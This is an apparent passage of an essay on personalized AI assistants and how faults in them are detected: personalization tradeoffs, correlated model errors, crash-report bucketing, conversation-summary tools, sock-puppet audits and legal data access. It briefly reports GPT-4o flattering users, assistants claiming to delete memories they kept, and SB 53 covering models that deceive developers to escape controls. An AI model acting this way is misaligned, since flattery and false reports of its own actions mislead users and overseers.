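GPT-4o's flattery lasted five days, while two of Claude's accidental faults lasted 15 and 30 days. This is consistent with people noticing a fault faster when it affects every user, but the incidents differed in other ways. Flattery was easy to recognize in a single answer, and ChatGPT had an enormous audience. The flattery also began with one large release, which gave OpenAI an obvious likely cause. A subtle error that reached everyone might have lasted much longer, and users might have spotted the same flattery quickly even if only a tenth of them had received it.

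The three published incidents are also a biased sample, so they can't show how long the typical fault goes unnoticed. Each caused enough complaints for a company to investigate and publish what it found. Faults that nobody noticed, or that users noticed and companies dismissed, don't appear in such accounts.

The Claude faults came from servers, a default setting and instructions that Anthropic gave to many users at once, not from personalization. They show that uneven symptoms can make a fault hard to diagnose, and that part of the argument applies to personalized assistants. But Anthropic could fix each of these faults for everybody at once.

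ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from a personalization feature, the "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI first clearly saw the habit in November 2025 but did not consider it especially alarming. It found the source only after GPT-5.4 brought another increase, and it retired the personality in mid-March 2026. While training the model to use "Nerdy", OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded it for metaphors about creatures. The habit then spread to users who had never chosen "Nerdy", because mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality as in answers with it.

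This fault was easier to trace than most because OpenAI could search for the word "goblin" and could sort the answers by personality, since many users had picked the same one. A habit of leaving out warnings would be much harder to search for. If that habit came from the assistant's memory of each user, sorting by configuration would produce millions of groups of one person each, unless OpenAI first found a way to identify similar memories.

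## What personalization offers and what uniform assistants cost

Developers could make faults easier to trace by giving everyone the same assistant. People could then test it together, as Twitter's users tested the site's photo cropping. But somebody has to choose how a uniform assistant behaves. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that answered "what does a wedding look like?" mainly with Western and American customs. Someone planning a wedding in Lahore can add the city to the question, an extra step that someone in Ohio doesn't need.

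### The case for an assistant that adapts

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers. Kirk and colleagues complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because these ratings typically came from fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines that a few developers had written. For WebGPT, five contractors supplied half of the data, according to an earlier version of the argument by Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), *Personalisation within bounds*. On this view, a uniform assistant already suits particular people, just not the ones who use it. (Both examples are old, and current developers may draw on more people.)

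Personalization helps most when the default suits a user poorly, for instance because they speak a dialect, mix languages or have a disability that affects communication. A blind user whose screen reader handles tables badly can ask for plain sentences once in custom instructions. With a uniform assistant, they would have to repeat the request in every chat, which people who like tables don't have to do. Expertise matters too, since a pharmacist and a worried parent may need quite different explanations of the same drug. A tutor is also more useful if it knows what a student has already learned.

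Kirk and colleagues list benefits and risks for individuals and for society:

| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Individuals** | Faster and more useful answers; respect for the user's values; control over the assistant; companionship | The effort of giving feedback; dependence; reinforced biases; profiling; treating the assistant as human; loss of privacy |
| **Society** | Better access for people whom current products serve badly; more values represented; wider participation; higher productivity | Unequal access; polarization; malicious use; lost jobs; environmental costs |

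Many of the risks come from the same features as the benefits. For example, people may come to depend on an assistant that is very useful, or reveal too much to one that seems to understand them. The table has no entry for weaker public oversight. Polarization is the closest entry, since it includes the loss of common ground between groups.

Kirk and colleagues propose limiting the risks with three layers of rules, in which a lower layer cannot override a higher one. The law forbids some things, such as personalizing a model to incite genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, so one might let users choose far-left or far-right values while another permits only centrist ones. Users decide the rest, such as reading level and style.

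This would stop the worst uses, but it wouldn't fully answer the complaint about imposed values, because companies would still control the middle layer. It also regulates what an assistant may do for a user without giving anyone else a way to find out what it does. Two assistants could obey all three layers and still give a man and a woman different salary advice without either person knowing.

### What 1,200 people wanted

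Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *Personalization Double Binds*, asked 1,200 people in the United States when they would want a chatbot to personalize its answers. Each person saw 20 questions from a set of 60. People most often wanted personalization for "What should I make for dinner tonight?" (66%) and least often for two questions about Python code (21%). People wanted personalization for 48% of subjective questions and 34% of objective ones.

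The researchers then compared these wishes with the replies from their spring 2025 field evaluation of 800 people's own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts. Seven questions appeared in both, and each asked for five suggestions. They measured personalization as the average share of a person's suggestions that were not among the five most common ones. By this measure, the chatbots personalized more than people wanted on most of these questions, including movies, but less than they wanted on cuisines and dating apps.

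The measure probably overstates personalization, because it counts unusual suggestions even if they appeared by chance. Findings of less personalization than people wanted are therefore more convincing than findings of more, and the real shortfalls are likely to be larger than measured. For cuisines, the lack of variety is obvious even without the measure. Of 387 ChatGPT users who got an answer, 378 got both Italian and Mexican among their five suggestions, while four got Ethiopian, three Chinese and one Vietnamese.

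Black participants worried more than White participants about both generic answers (6.2 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale) and stereotyped ones (6.4 against 3.6). Women also worried more than men about both. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, because turning personalization off risks generic answers and turning it on risks stereotyped ones. When the researchers simply told the bare GPT model a user's race, the stereotyping was extreme, and the model recommended the movie *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user. In real accounts, only one of 400 ChatGPT users got that recommendation.

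The survey asked people what they would like for themselves, one question at a time. It didn't ask whether they would give up some personalization so that others could check the assistant, and most people have probably never considered that tradeoff.

### When everyone shares a mistake

Uniform systems have another drawback, even if everyone likes the default. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants. They prove that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse on average even without such a disaster, and even when the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

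Here is an invented example along the lines of their model. Two firms each hire one of three applicants. One applicant is much better than the other two, who are equally good. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant who is still available. A firm's own recruiters rank the best applicant first 60% of the time, and otherwise second or third equally often. A commercial algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they work from one ranking and hire its top two, so the chance that one of them hires her is

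$$0.7 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 85\%$$

If both firms rely on their own recruiters, the first firm hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm makes a fresh choice between her and one other applicant, and picks her 70% of the time. The chance is then

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 88\%$$

Each firm would still choose the algorithm, because it improves the firm's own chances whatever the other firm does. The loss is small, and it disappears once the algorithm ranks her first more than 76% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyzes a different model of hiring and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

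An average error rate can hide whether the same people are rejected each time. Suppose three employers' programs each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject a given qualified applicant $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of the time. If the employers use the same program, all three reject that applicant 20% of the time, which is 25 times as often. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses this ratio to measure how much systems fail the same people. In its experiments, training models on the same data generally raised the ratio. Building them on the same base model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it.

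Buying from different companies offers less protection against shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had picked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got none.

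Shared mistakes are also a problem for collective scrutiny. Suppose three friends ask their assistants the same question, and each assistant has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the assistants always give identical answers, comparing them reveals nothing, because the friends agree even when all three answers are wrong. If the mistakes are independent, all three assistants are wrong on only one question in 1,000, and on about 27% of questions the friends see a disagreement they can investigate. Independent assistants can therefore alert people to a fault that nobody has recognized, while identical ones help people confirm a fault that somebody already has.

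### Do models make people's ideas more alike?

Monoculture may also affect what people write and think. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". Each model answered each request 50 times, and the researchers scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. Most metaphors for time involved a river, and two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about wealth and success.

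Answers to the same question will always have something in common, so a score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a fair comparison. The original study mentions that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only as a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original study's tests. The models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

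The critics also point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just be repeating a human habit. Neither study measured how varied people's own answers would be. Kim and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare the two, and it found that on creative tasks, models' answers resemble each other much more than people's do.

A 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, which Jiang and colleagues cite, found that generative AI made individual users more creative but reduced the diversity of what they produced as a group. Each user has reason to be pleased with the help, but the loss, like the gap between the couple's Apple Card limits, appears only when somebody compares different people's results.

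Simple changes to a prompt may help somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The answers became more varied by several measures, and the most common idea became less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

### Many versions of one model

Personalization may not cure monoculture. Most personalized assistants are the same model with different notes attached, and that model may make the same mistakes whatever the notes contain.

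The nearest test comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They had ten copies of a small model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The errors of any two copies had an average correlation of about 0.7, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that the copies always failed together. For $N$ forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

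$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies barely helps, because with a correlation of 0.7 even a million are worth only $1/0.7$, or about 1.43.

The researchers then gave the copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert. The correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, so the ten copies were worth about 2 independent forecasters instead of 1.6. Mixing two different models did slightly better, at 2.2. Real memories could lower the correlation more or less than these roles did, and the questions concerned common misconceptions, which models may be especially likely to share.

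Errors can also become less correlated without helping anyone. When Begin and colleagues greatly increased the randomness of the model's answers, the correlation dropped to 0.21, but accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. Memory could have a similar effect if irrelevant facts about users make their assistants fail on different questions. Gemini's lower test scores with simulated users are a small sign that this could happen.

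Research on personas, which are descriptions of people for a model to imitate, gives mixed results. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that models with very different personas still behaved alike, and that training them to follow personas didn't solve the problem. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that adding detail to personas made models' behavior less distinct. But *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) reports that deliberately varied personas produced more varied answers. Personalization may not have the same benefit, because nobody selects users' memories for variety.

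Even switching to another company's assistant may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

Personalization could thus combine the disadvantages of variety and sameness. Suppose the shared model gives three users the same false information about a medicine, one in a brisk list, another in a friendly paragraph, and the third with a reference to last week's doctor's appointment. If they compare answers, the differences in wording may make the agreement look like independent confirmation. If the model is instead wrong only for users with certain stored memories, the three may be unable to reproduce one another's answers. How often either happens in real accounts is unknown.

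### Style, priorities and facts

Whether personalization is worth its drawbacks depends on what it changes. Kirk and colleagues usefully distinguish between personalizing an assistant's style, its values and its knowledge of the user.

Variation in style does the least harm to oversight. Two people can check whether they received the same claim even if one version is formal and the other full of jokes. Varying style also brings the most obvious benefits of personalization, such as explanations people can understand. But style can affect substance. Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code lowered a test score by 3%. Developers would have to check that important content survives such changes.

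The case for uniform advice is weak when the answer depends on the user's priorities. There is no single right answer to whether a family should spend its savings on a bigger house or a longer holiday, and an assistant that always favored the house would impose somebody's values on everyone. But there is a strong case for making the reasons for the advice visible. If the assistant favors the house because the user once said that stability matters most, it can say so. The user can then object, and a friend with different priorities can see why the advice differs. The problem arises when the assistant guesses the priority, as the models in Born and colleagues' study apparently did when they recommended flexible hours more to women than to men.

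For facts and safety, the case for uniformity is stronger than the case for personalization. Disliking warnings doesn't make a medicine safer, even if the user wants the assistant to take their side. Answers should still vary with people's circumstances. Someone with kidney disease may need a lower dose, and a tenant in Ohio has different rights from one in Ontario, but the underlying rule is the same for everyone. A rough test is whether two users would swap answers if they swapped the relevant circumstances. If they wouldn't, because one has a friendlier history with the assistant or different political views, then personalization has changed something it shouldn't have.

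Such a test needs an agreed list of relevant factors, and people will disagree about what belongs on it. Age matters to a dose and perhaps to investment advice, but it is less clear whether it should affect a recommended salary. Published standards of behavior could settle some of these questions in advance. The survey suggests that users already make a similar distinction, though not a sharp one, since about a third still wanted objective answers personalized.

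Uniform facts and safety rules also bring back the danger of shared mistakes. If all users get the same wrong dose, checking a medical reference or asking someone who knows the subject would help much more than randomly varying the dose for each user. Personalized versions of one source mostly don't protect people from a common error the way independent sources do.

### A repeat of social media?

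The public argument over personalized AI is mostly about privacy, manipulation and choice. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote *It's (Getting) Personal*, has studied targeted advertising and social media for nearly a decade. Bogen argues in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that AI companies have the same incentives as social media companies. They need revenue, and because many language models are interchangeable, personalization gives users a reason to stay. The more information an assistant has about people, the better it can also steer them toward a sponsored product or keep them talking. People may use one assistant for work emails, blood test results and family quarrels, and what they reveal about one can affect the advice they get on another.

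Bogen also reports that some assistants said they had deleted a memory, but their later responses revealed that they had retained it. A reader replied that they had been unable to replicate this with ChatGPT and asked for the transcript. The two may have used different versions or settings, or the failure may occur only sometimes, and neither of them could easily tell which from the outside.

*How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, a 2026 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, makes the opposing case. It describes a recurring "privacy panic cycle". In the 2000s, for example, activists called radio tags in products "spy chips", but the tags ended up in hotel keycards and toll systems, and the resistance faded. ITIF argues that people now face far more information than they can sort through, so a system that remembers their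 needs gives them more practical freedom. It adds that consumers keep choosing personalized services whatever they tell pollsters, and that strict rules, such as Europe's, burden small companies most.

Both sides rely heavily on comparisons with earlier technologies. Bogen's comparison with social media is imperfect, since the 2020 experiments on Facebook's feed found little effect on political attitudes. ITIF's comparison with radio tags is even weaker, because an assistant can give its user medical advice, which the tag in a hotel keycard can't do.

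People also have to know about personalization before they can be said to choose it. Of the ChatGPT users in the study by Wang and colleagues, 68% had not known that ChatGPT kept a list of memories about them. After looking at theirs, 91% said they would keep using memory. By the end of the study, after seeing personalized answers to all 13 questions, only 26% still wanted personalization on. The drop suggests that continued use is weak evidence of informed approval, although people who have just spent half an hour thinking about personalization are not typical users.

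The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. ITIF supports transparency, user control and the right to move data to a competitor, and Bogen accepts that many people will find memory helpful. They disagree mainly over when to act. ITIF wants regulators to pursue demonstrable harms and leave the technology itself alone, while Bogen fears that waiting will repeat the mistakes made with social media. But even ITIF's more permissive approach requires someone to demonstrate the harms, including those that no single user's chats reveal, and that depends on being able to see what an assistant does across many users. Companies can cut off that access, and Bogen notes that in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its personalized ads.

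## Methods for observing a personalized system across many users

The company that runs an assistant can compare how the assistant behaves for different users, even when the users can't. Software companies have been able to make such comparisons since the late 1990s, and have used them to find faults that no customer could have traced. Outsiders have to piece together a comparison from simulated users, volunteers and whatever information the law lets them request.

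### Crash reports sorted by cause

When a program crashes on a Windows computer, Windows Error Reporting can send Microsoft a report if the user agrees. *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, Microsoft's account of the system's first ten years, says that about a billion computers ran it. Nobody could read all the reports, so the software sorts them into "buckets". Ideally, each bucket holds every report that one bug produces and nothing else.

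The user's computer labels a crash with the program, the component and the exact place in the code where it failed. Most reports contain little more than this label, and the system counts how many reports share it. When the count is high enough, the system alerts programmers, who can ask for more detail from later crashes, including the program's settings.

In one case, many computers were crashing in the same part of Windows, and 96% of them had a particular company's device driver (software that controls a piece of hardware). That figure meant something only because Microsoft could also see how common the driver was among computers that reported other errors. Suppose it was on 10% of them. The crash was then

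$$\frac{0.96/0.10}{0.04/0.90} = 216$$

times as common on computers with the driver as on those without it. The driver's maker looked and found the bug. A customer could have reported the crash every day for a year without learning any of this. OpenAI traced its goblins with the same sort of comparison, in which the "Nerdy" personality mentioned them about 78 times as often as everything else.

Microsoft's programmers fixed 5,000 bugs that the system found in test versions of Windows Vista, after other tools had already searched the code. Bugs that the system reported were also about five times as likely to be fixed as bugs that people reported. Microsoft says this is because automatic reports record what was happening inside the program, while people describe symptoms. Another reason may be that a crash is more clearly a bug than much of what people complain about. Counting reports also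 let programmers work on the bugs that affected the most people, "not just the bugs hit by the loudest customers". But counts can still mislead, since a single computer sent 27,000 reports during one malware outbreak.

Sorting failure reports into buckets works only if the labels are well chosen. In Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2020), the engineer Raymond Chen describes "bucket spray", which happens when a label includes something that keeps changing, such as the time. One bug may then cause tens of thousands of failures a day, each in its own bucket, and no bucket grows large enough to trigger an alert. A company that sorted bad answers by everything the assistant remembers about each user would have the same problem. If it ignored memory altogether, it would put unrelated faults in the same bucket.

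### Tracing a fault through many runs

A company can avoid choosing between these extremes by recording many small facts about each run and using statistics to find the ones that matter. In *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling*, Liblit, Aiken and colleagues (2003) added thousands of checks to ordinary programs, such as whether one number was larger than another. Running every check would slow a program down, so each ran only about once in every 1,000 opportunities.

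No single run reveals much, but users produce a great many runs. For an event that occurs in one run in 100, the number of runs needed for a 90% chance of recording it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - 0.9)}{\ln\left(1 - \frac{1}{100 \times 1000}\right)} \approx 230{,}258$$

If 60 million people each opened Microsoft Word twice a week, they would produce this many runs in 19 minutes.

The researchers tried the method on an encryption program that sometimes crashed when it asked whether to overwrite a file. They tracked 1,710 conditions over 2,990 runs, 88 of which crashed, and kept only the conditions that occurred in a crash and never in a successful run. Two were left: the file already existed, and the program received no reply to its question. The programmer had forgotten to allow for a missing reply.

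The bug in a calculator program was harder to find because it didn't always cause a crash, and no condition perfectly separated good runs from bad ones. A statistical model still identified a single line out of 8,910, where the mistake had been since at least 1992. Both tests used runs generated by a script, so they show that the analysis works but not that real users would agree to take part.

Real programs have several bugs at once. Liblit, Naik and colleagues (2005), in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, therefore scored each condition $P$ by how much it raised the risk of failure:

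$$\text{Increase}(P) = \frac{F_{\text{true}}}{F_{\text{true}} + S_{\text{true}}} - \frac{F_{\text{checked}}}{F_{\text{checked}} + S_{\text{checked}}}$$

Here $F$ and $S$ are the numbers of failed and successful runs. The first fraction covers runs in which the condition was true, and the second covers all runs in which the program checked it. After finding the best predictor of failure, the method discards every run in which that condition was true, as if somebody had fixed the bug, and searches again so that a common bug doesn't hide a rare one.

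To see how this might work for an assistant, suppose a company suspects that the memory "The user dislikes long warnings" makes answers about medicines worse. It looks at 10,000 chats about medicines. The memory was present in 1,000 of them, and 80 of those went wrong. Of the other 9,000, 180 went wrong. The score is

$$\frac{80}{1{,}000} - \frac{260}{10{,}000} = 5.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

A comparison with chats on all subjects could have blamed the memory for a risk that comes from medical questions in general.

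The company would still have to watch for false leads. Liblit and colleagues found that long commands predicted many kinds of failure in Unix programs but didn't help identify any particular bug, because longer commands turn on more unusual options. A long memory might likewise predict many kinds of failure without pointing to a cause. People who dislike warnings may also ask different questions, so a memory of that preference could be associated with failures it didn't cause. The company can check for this by rerunning the same chats without the memory, which outsiders can't do.

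The biggest obstacle is that the method needs each run to be labeled good or bad. Crashes can be labeled automatically, but an assistant that leaves out a warning finishes normally, and the chat counts as a success unless a user, an employee or another model detects the omission. Thumbs-up ratings are labels of a sort, but they were part of what went wrong with GPT-4o.

### Summaries of private conversations

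Anthropic has a tool, now called Anthropic Insights, that finds patterns in unlabeled chats. *Clio* (2024) compares the tool to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe its main stages:

1. A small language model writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details.
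2. Software groups similar descriptions and drops groups with few chats (fewer than 50, for example) or few users.
3. A larger model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
4. Another model grades the privacy of each summary from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as acceptable.

The tool has revealed patterns that nobody could see in a single chat. *Clio* reports that the tool exposed a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, which Anthropic then banned. It also showed where Anthropic's safety filters reacted too often or too rarely. Ordinary tests, Anthropic notes, require "knowing what to look for in advance". Ordinary users can also notice problems they weren't looking for, so in this respect the tool can stand in for them.

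Grouping chats by topic and summarizing each group is less suited to finding a fault with scattered symptoms. Suppose an assistant wrongly leaves out a warning for 60 people in one week. If they all asked about the same medicine, the summary might mention the omission. If they were spread evenly across 12 subjects, each subject's group would contain only five of the faulty answers among many other chats, and a two-sentence summary would probably not mention them. Anthropic could have the model that describes each chat's topic describe missing warnings instead, but it would have to suspect the fault already.

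Its privacy protections aren't guarantees either. Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy of the system on invented medical chats and showed that a determined outsider could sometimes get private details into the summaries. An outside team that tested the system for Anthropic could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the team didn't consider this kind of attacker.

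*Urania* (2025) proposes a similar tool with a mathematical guarantee, differential privacy. In its basic form, this means that for any two sets of chats, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record, and any set of possible results $O$,

$$P(\text{result in } O \mid D) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(\text{result in } O \mid D')$$

Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, one record can make a published result at most about 1.1 times as likely, and fifty records can make it up to $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as likely. A common fault can therefore still show up in the results, but a fault in only one person's chats must be almost undetectable, so the definition itself creates some conflict between privacy and finding rare faults.

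Outsiders have begun to get limited access. In spring 2026, three research groups designed studies of Claude's users, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed the results. Anthropic chose the groups, which came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, 2026). Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real use is "concentrated in a handful of labs" and that what the labs publish often answers their own questions.

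Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. These figures are useful, but they describe what people asked. A Republican and a Democrat could not use them to learn whether Claude treats them alike, and neither could check the figures against the conversations.

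All of these tools let a company do part of what users do when they compare experiences, and do some of it much better. A forum of Windows users would not have worked out that 96% of them shared a driver. But the company also takes over from users in deciding which patterns to look for and whether a pattern is a fault, and it can keep what it finds private. A user who thinks women get worse salary advice can post about it on a forum, but can't run the query that would check it.

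### Simulated users

Researchers without access to real accounts often simulate users, which auditors call sock puppets. The researcher gives each sock puppet a history or some personal details, asks questions on its behalf, and compares the answers across sock puppets. Hagar's test of one remembered sentence worked in much this way. The method doesn't expose real users' private data, and researchers can repeat the same question many times.

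Sock puppets are hard to make realistic. Wang and colleagues compared theirs with answers from 800 real accounts. They gave some sock puppets a random chat history, some a profile, and some the chats most relevant to each question. On requests for suggestions, both kinds with chat histories got less varied answers than real users did, while those with profiles tended to get more varied ones.

Whether profiles or histories are the better or more cautious choice depends on the question, because either can exaggerate or understate the variety of real answers. On the knowledge test, histories brought out new answers from GPT-4o mini on 23% of questions, and profiles on only 13%. Even sock puppets that match the variety of real answers can misrepresent who gets which answer. They could get Tesla recommendations exactly as often as real users do, but for the wrong people.

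Wang and colleagues suggest that other researchers use their data to calibrate sock puppets. They also want companies to provide anonymized profiles of users, or artificial ones with the same statistical makeup, and to explain how personalization works. Researchers would then depend partly on the company they are studying to build better sock puppets.

Abeliuk and colleagues want researchers to agree on common rules for this work, which they call situated interaction auditing. Many older audits test how a model judges people other than the user, for example by having it rank a man's and a woman's résumés. A model could pass every such test and still give a woman more timid advice when she asks about her own salary. A situated audit therefore keeps the request the same and changes only the signals about the person asking. These signals, such as a name, a writing style or a stated fact, are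 roughly the kinds of thing an assistant's memory contains. Researchers should test signals in combination and choose their measures in advance, so that they can't report only the ones that show a difference.

A study of Chilean names shows why audits need to test status and gender together. In employment advice, GPT-4o mini wrote more complex sentences to people with high-status names, by 0.33 standard deviations overall. The gap was 0.69 standard deviations among men and not significant among women, so an audit that tested only status would have missed the difference by gender.

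The rules don't make an audit realistic. People from different backgrounds phrase the same request differently, so an audit that holds the wording fixed leaves out part of what it is meant to study. Abeliuk and colleagues also wrote their own requests and put a name in a single message, with no memory of earlier conversations. They say the field needs a large collection of real conversations, along with information about the users, and that collecting one raises problems of consent and privacy.

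### Donated chat histories

Facebook moved to shut down the Citizen Browser panel, but researchers who study assistants have found a method that is harder to block, in which users download their own chat histories and donate them.

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), researchers recruited ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a site for paid online tasks. The participants downloaded their conversations with OpenAI's export feature, and a script on their own computers removed names, email addresses and similar details before the upload. The researchers then assessed the health advice ChatGPT had actually given them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in the same four countries to study the privacy risks of chat logs and memory.

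The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in Europe a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used this right to obtain and donate their ChatGPT histories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) uses the same collection to study what ChatGPT stores in its memory. Donated data can therefore show something about how an assistant personalizes, which a screenshot rarely does.

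Donations can also expose patterns that nobody involved could see. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) combined people's ChatGPT histories with their records from Prolific, a site where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Few submissions involved AI, and a small number of people accounted for most of those that did. The researchers who had commissioned the work routinely approved the AI-assisted submissions, and each saw only their own study.

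But even large panels are small compared with an assistant's user base. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 300 donors has it is

$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 26\%$$

If a problem affects one in 1,000 users, a sample of 1,252 people who donate their chats has a 71% chance of including at least one case, but one case wouldn't establish a pattern. Researchers would need 10,000 donors to expect ten cases. Donors also ask different questions, so their answers would differ even without personalization. Researchers could put a donor's question to an unpersonalized assistant several times and compare its answers with the one the donor received, although the model may have changed since the original chat.

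Few people want to donate their chat histories. Of the 2,884 regular ChatGPT users who qualified for the study behind the Prolific research, 767 finished it and donated their histories. When the researchers contacted those 767 again, they received 425 histories. Asking less of participants helps only to a limited extent. Wang and colleagues kept their survey to 13 questions because longer surveys had driven people away in trials.

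People who donate their chats aren't typical users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), users of the chatbot service Character.AI were more likely to share their chats if they were single, had used the service for longer or told chatbots more about themselves. Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured, as this study did, but not for a secret that made someone decline. Donated chats are therefore a poor source for detecting whether an assistant treats people badly when they mention an affair or a crime.

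Donors may also be unable to withdraw their data later. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) told participants that it could not delete their histories on request because, to protect their anonymity, it kept no link between each person and the data. Donated histories can also include details about relatives and colleagues who haven't agreed to the donation.

The company also keeps some control because it decides what the export contains. *Bowling with ChatGPT* lists files with conversations, the time and model used, feedback, shared chats and uploads. It doesn't list the full text that the model received with each question, which an investigator would want most.

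### Reports from inside the conversation

A company could let users report problems as they happen instead of collecting chats afterwards. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that existing audits rest on three doubtful assumptions: that researchers can define harm without watching real use, that members of a group agree on what harms them, and that harm stays the same over time. For example, a user may at first enjoy recipes from their own culture but later find it reductive that the assistant always suggests them.

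Cha proposes instead that users mark an answer as harmful during the chat and, if they like, explain why. The mark would affect how the assistant treats them from then on. Users could also see other people's descriptions of problems and adopt, change or reject them. Sharing these descriptions matters most for public oversight, because someone with only a vague sense that something was off might recognize it in another person's words, whereas Carmita Wood needed a conversation with Lin Farley and her students to do so.

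Even if an assistant would eventually learn what bothers each user without these reports, Cha argues that the burden would fall on people whom the default suits badly. They would have to correct it repeatedly and reveal more about themselves to do so, while everyone else would get a good assistant without that effort. Filling in reports is work too, as Cha accepts, so Cha wants reporting to be voluntary, with shared descriptions to spare people from writing everything themselves. People may also distrust the company that receives the reports, and some may abuse the reporting system.

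This is a position paper, and nobody has tested the design. It covers harms that users can feel and describe, so it would not catch the woman's salary advice or the missing warning, because neither would seem wrong to the user affected. It could also make assistants harder to compare. If a report changes only the reporter's own assistant, the fault disappears for that person and remains for everyone else. If the company also pooled the reports, they could provide the good and bad labels that Liblit and colleagues' method needs.

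### What the law lets outsiders see

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. The request goes through a national regulator, and the research must concern risks to society in the EU, such as effects on public health, elections or fundamental rights. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security problem.

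These rules will soon apply to at least ChatGPT's search function, but researchers haven't been able to test the new access yet. It is less clear whether they could request answers that ChatGPT wrote without searching the web, or the memories behind an answer. If the Commission has not designated an assistant, either by itself or as part of a larger service, its provider does not have to give researchers this access. The act also gives researchers easier access to data that is already public on a platform, which helps them study posts on a social network but hardly helps with private chats.

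Requests for the right data could answer questions that donations can't. Researchers could request statistics, without anyone's name, on how often answers about a certain medicine included a warning with the assistant's memory on and off. But someone has to think of the question first, and researchers approved by a regulator will see what is happening, while users won't.

US state laws on AI incidents focus instead on severe events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in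 damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers severe incidents but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

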